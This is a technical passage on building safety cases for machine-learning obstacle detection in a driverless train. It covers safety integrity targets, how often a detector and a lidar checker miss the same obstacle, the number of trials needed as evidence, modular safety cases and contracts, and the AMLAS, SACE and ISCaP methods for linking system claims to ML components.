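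## Choosing an architecture whose safety can be argued

Before comparing architectures, the train's designers need to know how close an ML detector could come to the target on its own. At SIL 1, a safety function may fail in up to one demand in 10. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the limit at SIL 4 is one in 10,000. In 2022, Adler and Klaes gave a range for learned classifiers of one error in 1,000 to one in 10. A classifier at the better end of that range would have to become ten times more reliable to reach SIL 4. One at the worse end would have to become 10,000 times more reliable to meet the strictest SIL 4 figure, one in 100,000.

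Newer railway results don't show that this gap has closed. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, tested several object detectors on images taken from the driver's point of view. The best one, after further training on 1,500 railway images, scored 71.2 out of 100 for detecting people. The score also reflects false detections and covers everyone labelled in an image, up to 71 people, so it doesn't mean that the detector would miss 28.8% of people on the track. A manufacturer with more training data might do much better.

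Errors per image are also different from failures per demand. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracking software drops a detected object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the stopped car in 10% of images and the misses were independent, 14 in a row would be almost impossible. But consecutive images are similar, so glare that hides the car in one will probably hide it in the next. The train's team therefore has to count missed obstacles per encounter.

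The gap is much narrower at the 1% target that Thomas and Conrad report for safe.trAIn. That target is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and some of the classifiers in Adler and Klaes's range would meet it. Another railway risk analysis that Thomas and Conrad cite was stricter, with levels starting at SIL 1 and reaching SIL 3 in exceptional cases. Better data on human drivers could change the target again. European rules allow simplified approval for a vision system whose functions and interfaces are similar to the driver's. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) therefore collects published measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles.

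### Why the detector can't carry the argument alone

Conventional safety software doesn't reach the higher levels through testing alone either. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is about 50%. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 10n hours without failure.

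Nobody can examine a neural network's weights in this way, so the detector gets no such credit. The designers can compensate by giving part of the job to components that engineers can examine. Adler and Klaes want a safety case to show first that conventional software could hardly replace the ML component and that the architecture limits the consequences of the component's failures, and only then to argue that the component itself is good enough.

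In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues found relatively little guidance in the aviation literature on how architectural choices affect safety requirements or how easily a system can be assured.

### Four protections and the claims they create

A protection supports an existing claim, but the safety case then needs new claims about the protection itself.

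| Protection | What it does | New claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional checker | Looks for obstacles using hand-written rules and can stop the train | It finds enough of the obstacles that the detector misses, and its signal arrives in time | Code review, trials with obstacles that the detector missed, timing tests |
| Dissimilar ML components with voting | Two or more networks with different designs, training data or sensors look for obstacles, and a voter combines their results | The networks rarely miss the same obstacle, and the voter combines their results correctly | Tests of all the networks on the same encounters, conventional verification of the voter |
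| Runtime monitor with fallback | Detects conditions outside the range that the safety argument covers and puts the train into its fallback state | It reacts in time, the fallback state is safe, and a faulty monitor can't block the brakes | Trials with unfamiliar images, analysis of where the train might stop, analysis of the connections to the brakes |
| Plausibility check against a map | Compares the detector's output with what the map shows at the train's position | The map is up to date, and the train knows where it is | Survey and update records, positioning tests |

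Each protection can also stop the train unnecessarily, so each one reopens the claim about needless stops.

A checker can find missed obstacles only if it examines the track itself. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, built a checker for a network that detects railway signals. It took the part of the image where the network had found a signal and looked for expected features, such as contours. In their simulation, this removed every false detection. However, the checker could not find signals the network had missed, because it then had no part of the image to examine. The lidar-based checker on the example train doesn't have this limitation because it has its own sensor.

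With several ML components, safety depends heavily on how the voter combines their results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the fatal collision between an Uber self-driving car and a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's radar detected the pedestrian, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A safety case that claimed only that the sensors would detect a pedestrian would have been correct, even though the car hit her.

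The three claims for the monitor are adapted from *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), which discusses adding AI to a plant or vehicle that already has a working control system. In that paper, the monitor returns control to the old system if the AI takes the plant or vehicle outside defined limits. The train's monitor reacts only to unfamiliar images, so it will not intervene if the detector misses a person in an image that resembles the detector's training data.

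A map can show that there should be a signal ahead, but not that a tree has fallen across the track. Gruteser and colleagues used one as a "safety shield" in a simulated shunting yard. If the network found no signal where the map showed one, the train stopped. They ran 500 simulations of each combination of protections:

| Protections | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance travelled (simulation units) |
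|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Map-based shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Both | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The unprotected train was perfectly safe because it soon detected a signal that didn't exist and stopped. Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe, because the checker sometimes rejected a correctly detected stop signal. If the train had already seen that signal giving permission to proceed, the shield no longer applied and the train could run past it. The images came from videos of a single route, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the result shows that a team can't assume the benefits of separately tested protections will add up.

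### Does the train meet its target?

Take new, invented figures for the example train. The detector misses 4% of obstacles and the lidar-based checker misses 10%. Either can stop the train, so the train misses an obstacle only if both do:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(checker misses, given that the detector has missed)

| Share of the detector's misses that the checker also misses | Both miss | Target of 1% |
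|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent misses) | 0.4% | Met |
| 20% | 0.8% | Met |
| 25% | 1.0% | Just met |
| 50% | 2.0% | Not met |

In every row, the detector misses 4% of all obstacles and the checker misses 10%. Separate tests of the two components would therefore give the same results whether or not the train met its target. Without evidence about how often both miss the same obstacle, the team could claim only that the train misses at most 4% of obstacles, since the checker might miss everything that the detector misses.

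Suppose the team runs the checker on the detector's misses and finds that the checker also misses 20% of them. The baseline for the train is then 0.8%, twice what it would be if the two missed independently. As before, this figure applies only to the tested versions.

The channels' misses coincide partly because some situations, such as fog or a sharp bend, are difficult for any sensor. The channels may also share a power supply. Other situations are so unusual that no developer thinks of them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a human-driven car in San Francisco that hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. They doubt that any test set would have included such a collision.

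They conclude that nobody can feasibly validate the independence of failures with the confidence that a very low failure rate requires. It is possible to gain modest confidence and to detect signs that failures are not independent. Some established methods assume independence. According to *Cyber LOPA* (2020), layer of protection analysis, which the process industry uses to decide whether a plant needs another safety function, assumes that all the layers are independent. Applied to the train, that assumption would give 0.4%. According to an article on the Fraunhofer IKS website, how to argue for sufficient independence between subsystems is still an open topic for the working group Safety & Architecture, which studies designs for highly automated driving.

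At a target of 1%, the team can avoid the problem by testing both channels together and counting the obstacles that the train misses. If the true PFD were 1%, the chance of n independent trials without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.0500 (just above 5%)

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The team therefore needs 299 trials without a single miss. One miss would raise the requirement to 473 trials.

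A train with a true PFD of 0.8% would probably fail this test, because its chance of completing 299 trials without a miss is 0.992²⁹⁹, or about 9%. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that such a train meets the 1% target, the team would need to plan for about 14,000 trials and allow for some misses. A design that is only slightly better than its target therefore needs many more trials to support its safety case, and a better checker may cost less than running them.

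The trials also have to be representative. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to select them at random from the conditions the system will meet, and to reproduce those conditions accurately. For example, driving past the same dummy 299 times on a sunny afternoon would not count as 299 independent trials.

### Layers of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures by asking whether engineers could justify strong claims about them. They mostly consider self-driving cars and divide the ML part into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and control, which decides what to do.

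| Architecture | Can engineers assure its safety? |
|---|---|
| 1. ML perception and control with no checker | No |
| 2. As 1, plus a conventional backup checker that doesn't depend on ML perception | Yes |
| 3. As 1, plus a conventional checker that tests planned actions but relies on the ML perception | No |
| 4. As 1, plus both kinds of checker | Yes, because of the backup |
| 5. As 3, but the action checker has its own ML perception | No |
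| 6. As 3, but dissimilar ML perception systems build one shared model | Weakly |
| 7. As 6, plus a conventional backup checker | Yes |
| 8. As 7, but with several backups for different micro-ODDs | Yes |

Architecture 3 fails because the checker can only be as good as the perception system. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, even a checker whose code has been proved correct will approve a plan to drive straight on.

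Adding weaker layers in front of the backup can reduce how often it is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system only has to support the claim that shutdowns will be rare, which needs much less evidence. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same arrangement for ML components, with a simple last layer and outer layers that ideally prevent it from ever being needed.

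The example train is closest to architecture 2, with the lidar-based checker as the backup. But Bloomfield and Rushby expect the backup to be dependable enough to support the safety claim by itself, and this checker misses one obstacle in ten. The train's argument therefore depends on measuring how well the detector and checker work together. This measurement is feasible at 1%, but at SIL 4 it would take about 30,000 trials without a miss, so the designers would need a far better backup.

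The main disagreement is over whether a conventional component could be that good. Winther and Fredriksen think that cars could avoid collisions using lidar or radar and simple rules, which would leave AI to make the ride smoother. Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful, because conventional software can form only a crude picture of the surroundings, and emergency braking isn't the right response to every hazard. Choosing a response is easier for a train, because it can't steer around an obstacle, but its checker still can't distinguish a cardboard box from a person lying across the rails.

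### LOPAAS and the cost of assuming the worst

Layers that always use worst-case assumptions can make a vehicle slow and hesitant. The LOPAAS project (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems) aimed to solve this problem. Two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the University of York ran it from 2021 to 2024. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021) describes the plan to develop a reference architecture and a safety argument for autonomous systems.

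Its central idea is *dynamic risk management*, in which the system estimates the risk of its current situation as it operates. In Fraunhofer's example, a driverless warehouse vehicle could use a worker's current task, or people's earlier movements at that spot, to estimate how likely the worker is to step into its path, and brake only if necessary. The train might similarly slow down beside a crowded platform but not on a fenced section of track.

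*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) uses simulation to estimate how much a vehicle might gain from this approach. One vehicle follows another, and it has to keep further back if the leading vehicle's tyres have good grip, because that vehicle can then stop abruptly. Always assuming the best possible grip required an average gap of 14.7 metres. In the most successful of four designs, an ML component estimated the grip and its uncertainty, and the controller chose a grip value that was cautious enough for the situation. This reduced the average gap by 29%, to 10.4 metres. With a slower reaction time, the reduction was only 13%.

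The shorter gap is safe only if the uncertainty estimates are right. The safety case therefore needs a new claim that they are, which was an assumption in the simulation. Groß and colleagues also don't resolve how the uncertainties of different ML components depend on each other, which is the same problem as the overlap between the train's detector and checker.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) reports that the LOPAAS partners completed a reference architecture and that their results went into ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) and ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety). The publication gives no failure rates for a vehicle built on this architecture.

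### Comparing variants and their false alarms

The number of possible combinations of protections grows quickly. Thomas and Conrad recommend *product-line engineering*, a method that manufacturers use for families of similar products. Engineers describe the common parts once, list the options, and write rules for which options can go together. They can then assess the safety of each permitted variant.

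For the train, the second channel could be a second ML detector, a lidar-based checker or a radar-based one. The monitor and map check are optional, and the brake controller could respond to either channel or only when both agree. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 variants, plus four with no second channel. If the engineers record the claims that each option requires, they can also list what the safety case for each variant would have to show.

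The table compares four of the variants using the baseline figures. The rates of needless stops are also invented, and the table assumes that false alarms from different components never coincide. The earlier claim allows at most one needless stop per 10,000 km.

| Variant | Obstacles missed | Needless stops per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 4% | 0.4 |
| Detector and checker, either can stop the train | 0.8% | 0.9 |
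| Detector and checker, both must agree | 13.2% | 0 |
| Detector, checker and monitor, any can stop the train | At most 0.8% | 1.2 |

Requiring the channels to agree eliminates the needless stops, but the train then misses every obstacle that either channel misses. Adding the monitor pushes the number of needless stops over the limit. Only the second variant meets both targets, but it has no protection against unfamiliar images.

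The usual objection to protections is that they stop the train unnecessarily and add parts that can fail. Winther and Fredriksen accept that an AI component will sometimes trigger the safety functions unnecessarily. They consider this a reliability problem, which is preferable to a safety problem because it needs less rigorous assurance. This argument is less convincing for a train, since hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor.

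Bloomfield and Rushby take the objection seriously and conclude that engineers have to design all the layers together. Otherwise, the normal control system may choose a safe manoeuvre that triggers a more sensitive emergency system. On a bend, for example, the train's lidar might point at a wall beside the track. The checker would then order an emergency stop unless its rules accounted for the curve.

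The designers could also let the monitor slow the train instead of stopping it, much like the limitation system in a nuclear power station. In the example, this would bring needless stops back to 0.9 per 10,000 km. The designers would have to rewrite the claim that the train stops for unfamiliar images, and show that at the lower speed the checker alone could detect enough obstacles in time. The checker misses 10% of obstacles at present, so they would need evidence that it misses far fewer at that speed.

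## Dividing the argument into modules that follow component boundaries

If the designers let the monitor slow the train instead of stopping it, they change only one component, but they have to find every claim that relied on the old behaviour. A *modular safety case* is meant to shorten that search by dividing the argument into modules that follow the design's component boundaries and recording what each module depends on from the others. If a changed component still provides everything the other modules depend on, the team should have to revise only that component's module.

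*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) develops modular safety cases for configurable aircraft computers. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it supports, the evidence and context it uses, and the claims that other modules have to support. Two modules fit together if one supports a claim that the other needs and their contexts are compatible. In Kelly's example of a mismatch, the assumed operating temperature is 10–20°C in one module and 20–30°C in the other, so the combined argument, read literally, applies only at exactly 20°C.

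Kelly also advises authors to specify the result a module needs rather than how to achieve it. For example, the brake controller's module should require "an obstacle signal in time" rather than "a signal from the lidar". The operator could then replace the lidar with a radar without anyone having to rewrite the argument about the brakes.

### The Modular Software Safety Case process

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, used MOD funding to turn this idea into a procedure. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) explains that the group did this because its members had found that the cost of recertifying a changed system depended on the size of the system, not the size of the change. For many changes, that cost approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification.

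Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, summarise the procedure in eight steps. Applied to the train, they might look like this:

1. Predict the changes. The team lists the changes it expects over the train's life, then shortens the list by considering how likely, frequent, large, complex and relevant to safety they are. Two obvious ones are retraining the detector every six months and replacing the lidar after a few years.
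2. Choose the boundaries. The team divides the software into *blocks* of one or more components and gives each block exactly one module. It adds other modules for hazards and for the combined behaviour of the blocks.
3. Write the modules. For each block, the team records what the block guarantees and what it depends on, then supports the guarantees with argument and evidence.
4. Connect the modules, so that every claim needing outside support has a supporting claim in another module.
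5. When a change comes, assess which blocks and modules it affects.
6. Rewrite those modules.
7. Reconnect them to the rest.
8. Appraise the resulting safety case.

The predicted changes matter most in the second step. Retraining the detector also means updating the monitor. A team that expects to retrain often can put both into one block, so that retraining affects one block's module instead of two. But a new camera would also affect both the detector and the monitor, which is a reason to add it to the same block. That block would then contain three of the train's five components, which would make dividing the argument much less useful. Fenn and colleagues found that many predicted changes led to trade-offs with each other or with the design. They recommend assessing the design and the division of the argument together.

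Linking modules directly can undo some of the benefit of dividing the argument. If one module refers to a goal in another, a change to the second may force an edit to the first. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, therefore puts a small contract module between them to record which goal supports which and why. Kelly had proposed tables for this, but the working group found that they had no place for the reasoning, so it drew the links in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) instead.

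### Safety contracts for the detector and the checker

A *safety contract* states what a component guarantees if its stated assumptions hold. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate distinguish safety contracts from other software contracts by whether the guarantee can be traced to a hazard. They also suggest recording how much confidence the evidence justifies and whether the contract is still likely to change.

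Here are contracts for two of the train's components, with invented figures that match the earlier miss rates of 4% and 10%.

| | ML obstacle detector | Lidar-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The camera delivers a sharp eight-megapixel image within 0.1 seconds | The lidar's window is clean |
| | The train is within its ODD and travelling at no more than 60 km/h | The train is within its ODD and travelling at no more than 60 km/h |
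| | The obstacle is already on the track when the train is 200 metres away | The obstacle is already on the track when the train is 200 metres away |
| Guarantee | It signals at least 96% of people and heavy obstacles within 0.5 seconds of receiving an image taken at 200 metres | It signals at least 90% of people and heavy obstacles within 0.5 seconds of the train coming within 200 metres |
| Confidence | Recall and timing tests | Trials on a test track |
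| Status | Confirmed for version 5 only | Design target, may change |

A guarantee *discharges* an assumption if the assumption must be true whenever the guarantee is. Suppose the camera guarantees G₁ under assumption A₁, and the detector guarantees G₂ under assumptions A₂ and A₃. In symbols, where ⇒ means "implies":

A₁ ⇒ G₁

(A₂ and A₃) ⇒ G₂

If G₁ ⇒ A₂, then (A₁ and A₃) ⇒ G₂.

The camera's guarantee G₁ discharges A₂, which no longer appears in the last line, but the combined argument now depends on A₁. If the camera's supplier guarantees only two-megapixel images, G₁ doesn't imply A₂, and the team discovers the mismatch before building the train.

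The detector and checker can discharge an assumption in the same way. Suppose the brake controller guarantees to stop the train before it reaches an obstacle if a signal arrives while the train is at least 180 metres away. At 60 km/h, the train covers 16.7 metres per second. The camera and detector together take up to 0.6 seconds, so their signal arrives with 190 metres left. The checker's signal arrives with about 192 metres left, so either is early enough. If the supplier relaxed the detector's limit to 1.5 seconds, only 173 metres would be left and the detector would no longer discharge the assumption.

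However, both guarantees are percentages, so each discharges the assumption only for the obstacles that its component signals. The contracts also leave out how often the two components miss the same obstacle. The 0.8% figure for the whole train depends on this measured rate, so the claim about the rate needs its own module.

A component can satisfy its contract even when one of the contract's assumptions is false. If dirt covers the camera lens, for example, the detector could miss every person on the track without its supplier breaching the contract. The manufacturer therefore has to trace each assumption to another component that discharges it, or establish that no component can.

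No component on the train can guarantee the assumption that the obstacle is already on the track when the train is 200 metres away, because someone might step off a platform when the train is only 50 metres away. This assumption has to become a limit on use, like the rule about workers' clothing for the infrared camera. The operator might allow 60 km/h only on fenced track and require the train to pass platforms much more slowly. In the scheme that Adler and Klaes describe, the supplier argues for the properties of a component, the manufacturer for the intended use of the system, and the operator for its actual use. The condition of the fences would belong in the operator's part of the safety case.

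### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The table may leave out some assumptions, even if the team deals with every one it lists. Graydon and Bate argue that neither formal analysis nor careful engineers can be relied on to find all of a component's assumptions. Jaradat and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about forty seconds after take-off in 1996. Its developers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, and the software failed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. They had paid no attention to the software's assumptions because it had worked on Ariane 4.

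Graydon and Bate therefore want engineers to repeat the hazard analysis for each system that uses a component. Engineers also need new evidence for some claims. Compiling the same program for a different processor can change its speed, so the supplier's timing test supports the detector's 0.5-second limit only if the test used the train's hardware and settings. A review showing that the test plan covers the requirements may still be valid. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) therefore separates contracts that are relevant in every system from those specific to one.

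### Digital Dependability Identities

The manufacturer can learn from a contract that the detector needs sharp images, but not why. A *Digital Dependability Identity* (DDI) is a machine-readable package that includes the reasons. Its core is a formalised safety case for a component or system. Adler and Klaes describe how the safety case links to the hazard and risk analysis, the architecture, and fault models such as fault trees, which show how faults combine to cause a failure.

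Suppose the detector's fault tree shows that a blurred image can lead to a missed person, and the camera's shows that a loose lens can lead to a blurred image. An engineer can join the two trees to trace a loose lens to a missed person, and then to the claim that a missed person would undermine. This works only if both suppliers mean the same thing by "blurred". The trees also won't show why the detector misses a person in a sharp image, since nobody can trace that failure to a particular fault in the network.

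DDIs came out of DEIS, an EU-funded research project. In a scenario from *DEIS* (2021), a manufacturer gives its suppliers safety requirements, and each supplier returns a DDI containing claims, argument and evidence for its component. The manufacturer then combines the DDIs, partly automatically, into a safety case for the whole system. The suppliers need a common format for this, which *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023) presents as tool-independent.

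### Changes that cross the boundaries

Kelly suggests testing a proposed division by going through likely changes and checking whether each would affect one module, several modules or most of the safety case. Ideally, each would affect only one module.

Jaradat and colleagues tried the working group's process on a fuel gauge for Scania trucks, using one change. Engineers would merge the low-fuel warning into the program that estimates the fuel level, to make room for a function that estimates the remaining driving distance. Although the researchers had planned for this change, it affected three of the five modules in their simplified safety case. Their list omits the fuel estimation module, which would take over the warning, so four may be a fairer count.

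The train has harder cases:

- *Shared training data.* The detector and monitor both depend on the same images. If the team gives these images their own module, it makes the dependency visible, but a new data set still reopens the arguments about both components. Putting everything into one block keeps the change inside one module by making the module bigger.
- *Shared sensors.* The detector and monitor both assume a sharp image. If the lens gets dirty, neither guarantee applies, so the team can't count on the monitor to notice that the detector has stopped working. A safety case that treated their failures as independent would be wrong, even if each module were correct. Kelly warns of this kind of contradiction, where evidence in one module assumes independence and a system model in another shows a connection.
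- *Interactions.* If the camera and the checker share a network, the team could write a module for it, guaranteeing prompt delivery provided that no device exceeds its share of the traffic. The camera's supplier would then have to guarantee a limit on its data.

Bate and Kelly recommend giving combined effects their own modules, but this works only for effects that somebody has already thought of. Graydon and Bate give the example of a car's speed control and stability control, which may interact dangerously on a slippery road. An engineer who reads the two contracts separately could easily overlook the interaction.

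Trials of the complete train also span several modules, because replacing a component puts the results out of date even if the new component has the same guarantee. The team can limit this by testing components separately where possible, but it still needs those trials to show how the components work together.

### What suppliers keep private

Fenn and colleagues note that modules also let a supplier argue for a component's guaranteed properties without knowing who will buy the component or which hazards the final product will have. The supplier can keep its methods private by publishing the contract but not the argument that supports it.

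The working group's notation allows for this by distinguishing public goals, which other modules may use, from private ones. Only the module's owner can change a goal's status. Changes to a module are easier to assess when it has few public goals, because other modules' arguments can depend on less of it. But Fenn and colleagues found that the person assembling the safety case may need to see private goals to ask the owner to make the right ones public.

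A reviewer may need to see even more. Suppose the detector's supplier publishes the 96% figure but keeps its test images secret. The reviewer can check whether 96% is enough for the train's argument, but not whether the images include anyone lying on the track. Adler and Klaes consider this conflict between secrecy and review fundamental. Organisations know different things, so an outsider may find a counterargument that the supplier missed, but only if they can read the argument.

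The manufacturer could test the detector on its own images, or an independent assessor could inspect the supplier's images under a confidentiality agreement. Testing would better protect the supplier's secrets, but it would reveal only the problems that the manufacturer thought to test for. Inspection seems the better choice for a component whose failure could kill someone. The manufacturer should make access a condition of the purchase, since it will have little leverage afterwards.

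### Has modularity saved any money?

The working group built a modular safety case for an aircraft's mission computer in parallel with the conventional one. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible, but they give no costs for either version. The group aimed to lower recertification costs, but it was still developing the part of the process for handling changes. Fenn and colleagues expect less benefit for small systems and for those that will rarely change, because later savings may never make up for the extra analysis at the start.

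The DEIS project paper *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems*, by Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues, compares four industrial systems before and after applying DDIs. One of the systems is an emergency brake function for train control at Siemens. The average score for efficiency during development rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Teams from the participating companies set these scores by expert judgement and consensus, however, and Regan and colleagues report no hours or money saved. Siemens described its improvement as something it was "expecting". Its score rose from 0.05 to 0.95, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. Without Siemens, the average increase is 0.22. Siemens's score for maintainability, which covers how easily engineers can analyse, modify, test and reuse a system, rose only from 0.51 to 0.55.

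## Connecting system-level safety claims to a machine-learning component

The detector's contract guarantees a signal for at least 96% of people and heavy obstacles, but its supplier can't test that until somebody decides what counts as a person and as a miss. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) makes this point about the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Somebody has to specify what makes something a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden a pedestrian can be, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate without acting unsafely.

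The last two answers depend on the brakes, the speed and the other components, which the people training the detector may know little about, so the argument often has a gap at this point. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found such a gap in an earlier safety case template. The template included sample claims that an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it did not show how the detector's accuracy affected the crash rate.

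### Guidance for the system and guidance for the component

The University of York publishes separate guidance for autonomous systems and for their ML components. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system, from the first concept down to the requirements for its subsystems. AMLAS covers the ML components.

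Under SACE, engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to control those hazards. They then work down through the design tier by tier, supporting every safety requirement with evidence, more detailed requirements at the next tier, or both. They must also address any hazards the design introduces, such as a shared network that delays the checker's signal.

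AMLAS starts from the requirements that the system's engineers allocate to the ML component, along with descriptions of the component, the architecture and the operating environment. These requirements don't yet include any ML technique or metric. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The ML team turns this into requirements to locate a specified feature to within 5 pixels and to identify people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. AMLAS doesn't explain where the 0.93 comes from.

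The ML team also passes information back to the system's engineers. For example, if the team discovered that the detector overlooks people in white clothing against snow, the engineers would have to reassess the hazard.

The component's argument assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and the system's safety case has to show that they are. On the train, the detector is allowed to miss 4% of obstacles only because the checker finds most of the ones it misses. If a designer removed the checker, every claim in the detector's argument could remain true, but the 4% limit would be far too lenient.

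Hawkins, Habli and Kelly include preserving the intent of requirements among the principles of software safety assurance that they consider constant across domains and projects. Under SACE, the requirements at each tier should likewise preserve the intent of those above. A reviewer can't trace that intent through a detector's weights, so Burton proposes that engineers set limits on the detector's errors and infer from samples that it stays within them. The reviewer then has to judge whether the limits and samples preserve the intent.

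*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a full safety case for an ML component in a pedestrian emergency brake. It describes AMLAS as high-level guidance that engineers have to work out in detail for each case. Zeller and Schnitzer note that the argument was huge even for this system's very restricted ODD, and that it wasn't clear whether the argument was complete.

### From a crash to a single image

Salay and colleagues' Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a GSN template for the missing part of the argument. Their case study is a lidar-based detector in a car that drives at up to 40 km/h through a small city, in clear summer daylight. The hazard is a stopped car ahead. The argument has six steps:

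1. Limit the crashes. The top claim sets a maximum probability that the car is in a crash caused by a perception error at a randomly chosen moment. It assumes that every other component works as designed.
2. Divide the claim by hazard. For each hazard, engineers describe a driving scenario and the sequence of errors that would make it dangerous. A residual claim covers any hazards they left out.
3. Divide each hazard's probability into three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how often the dangerous errors occur in it, and how often those errors end in a crash. A further claim states that no perception-caused crash can occur in the scenario without those errors.
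4. Divide the error rate by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded scenes.
5. Link the sequence of errors to errors in single images.
6. Measure the errors in single images on a suitable test set.

As in the earlier stopped-car scenario, the dangerous pattern is at least 14 misses: nine before the tracking software drops the car, then five more. The five come from physics and simulation, which showed that a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five images at 10 per second, could be enough to cause a crash. The longest approach contains 55 images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and misses are independent, then

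P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 55.

C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 55. Salay and colleagues count a scene as crowded if it has more than 10 objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
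| Upper limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by their shares gives a chance of about 0.01% per approach. Salay and colleagues pessimistically assume that there is a stopped car at every intersection and that 14 misses always cause a crash. Their final limit for this hazard is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

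The probability limit is small, but it applies to each tenth of a second. An hour contains 36,000 of these intervals, so the limit would allow about one crash every 126 hours. Salay and colleagues don't claim that this rate is acceptable, and the true rate could be much lower. But the calculation shows why a safety case has to give the unit along with the probability.

The breakdown also shows the team where to improve. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for almost 90% of the limit because the team tested only 67 crowded images, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded images and measured the same 4.5%, the limit would have been about a ninth as high, with no change to the detector.

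A change elsewhere in the architecture can have the opposite effect. If the tracker gave up after five misses instead of nine, ten misses would be enough to cause a crash. The limit on the chance of a dangerous sequence in ordinary scenes would rise almost 300-fold. The detector's test report would still be accurate, but the requirement it supported would be out of date.

The weakest part of the case study is the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector always misses one car in 1,000. This adds about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per image, which could easily go unnoticed in testing, and about the same to the chance of a dangerous sequence, which is ten times the total they calculated.

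### A threshold that experts relaxed

Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues derive requirements for a car that keeps itself in its lane. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. They allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of this to the perception system, which fails if its estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. Assuming that errors tend to persist from one image to the next, they calculate that the lane detector needs an accuracy of at least 97.3%.

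They then lower the threshold to 88.9%, citing protections elsewhere in the architecture and offline validation results. This raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%, but they don't show how they arrived at the new figure. They still use the 2.7% limit to derive the thresholds for recall (0.910) and precision (0.995), where precision is the share of the detector's signals that are correct.

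The lower threshold may be justified, but a reader can't tell which protections it depends on. If someone removed one of them, nobody would know how much to raise the threshold. The safety case should list these protections next to the threshold and explain how they justify it.

### Micro-ODDs as an intermediate level

A single threshold for the whole ODD can also hide large differences between conditions. Thomas and Conrad recommend micro-ODDs, which are small sets of conditions. Engineers can write a separate requirement for each set, which adds a level between the system requirement and the trained model.

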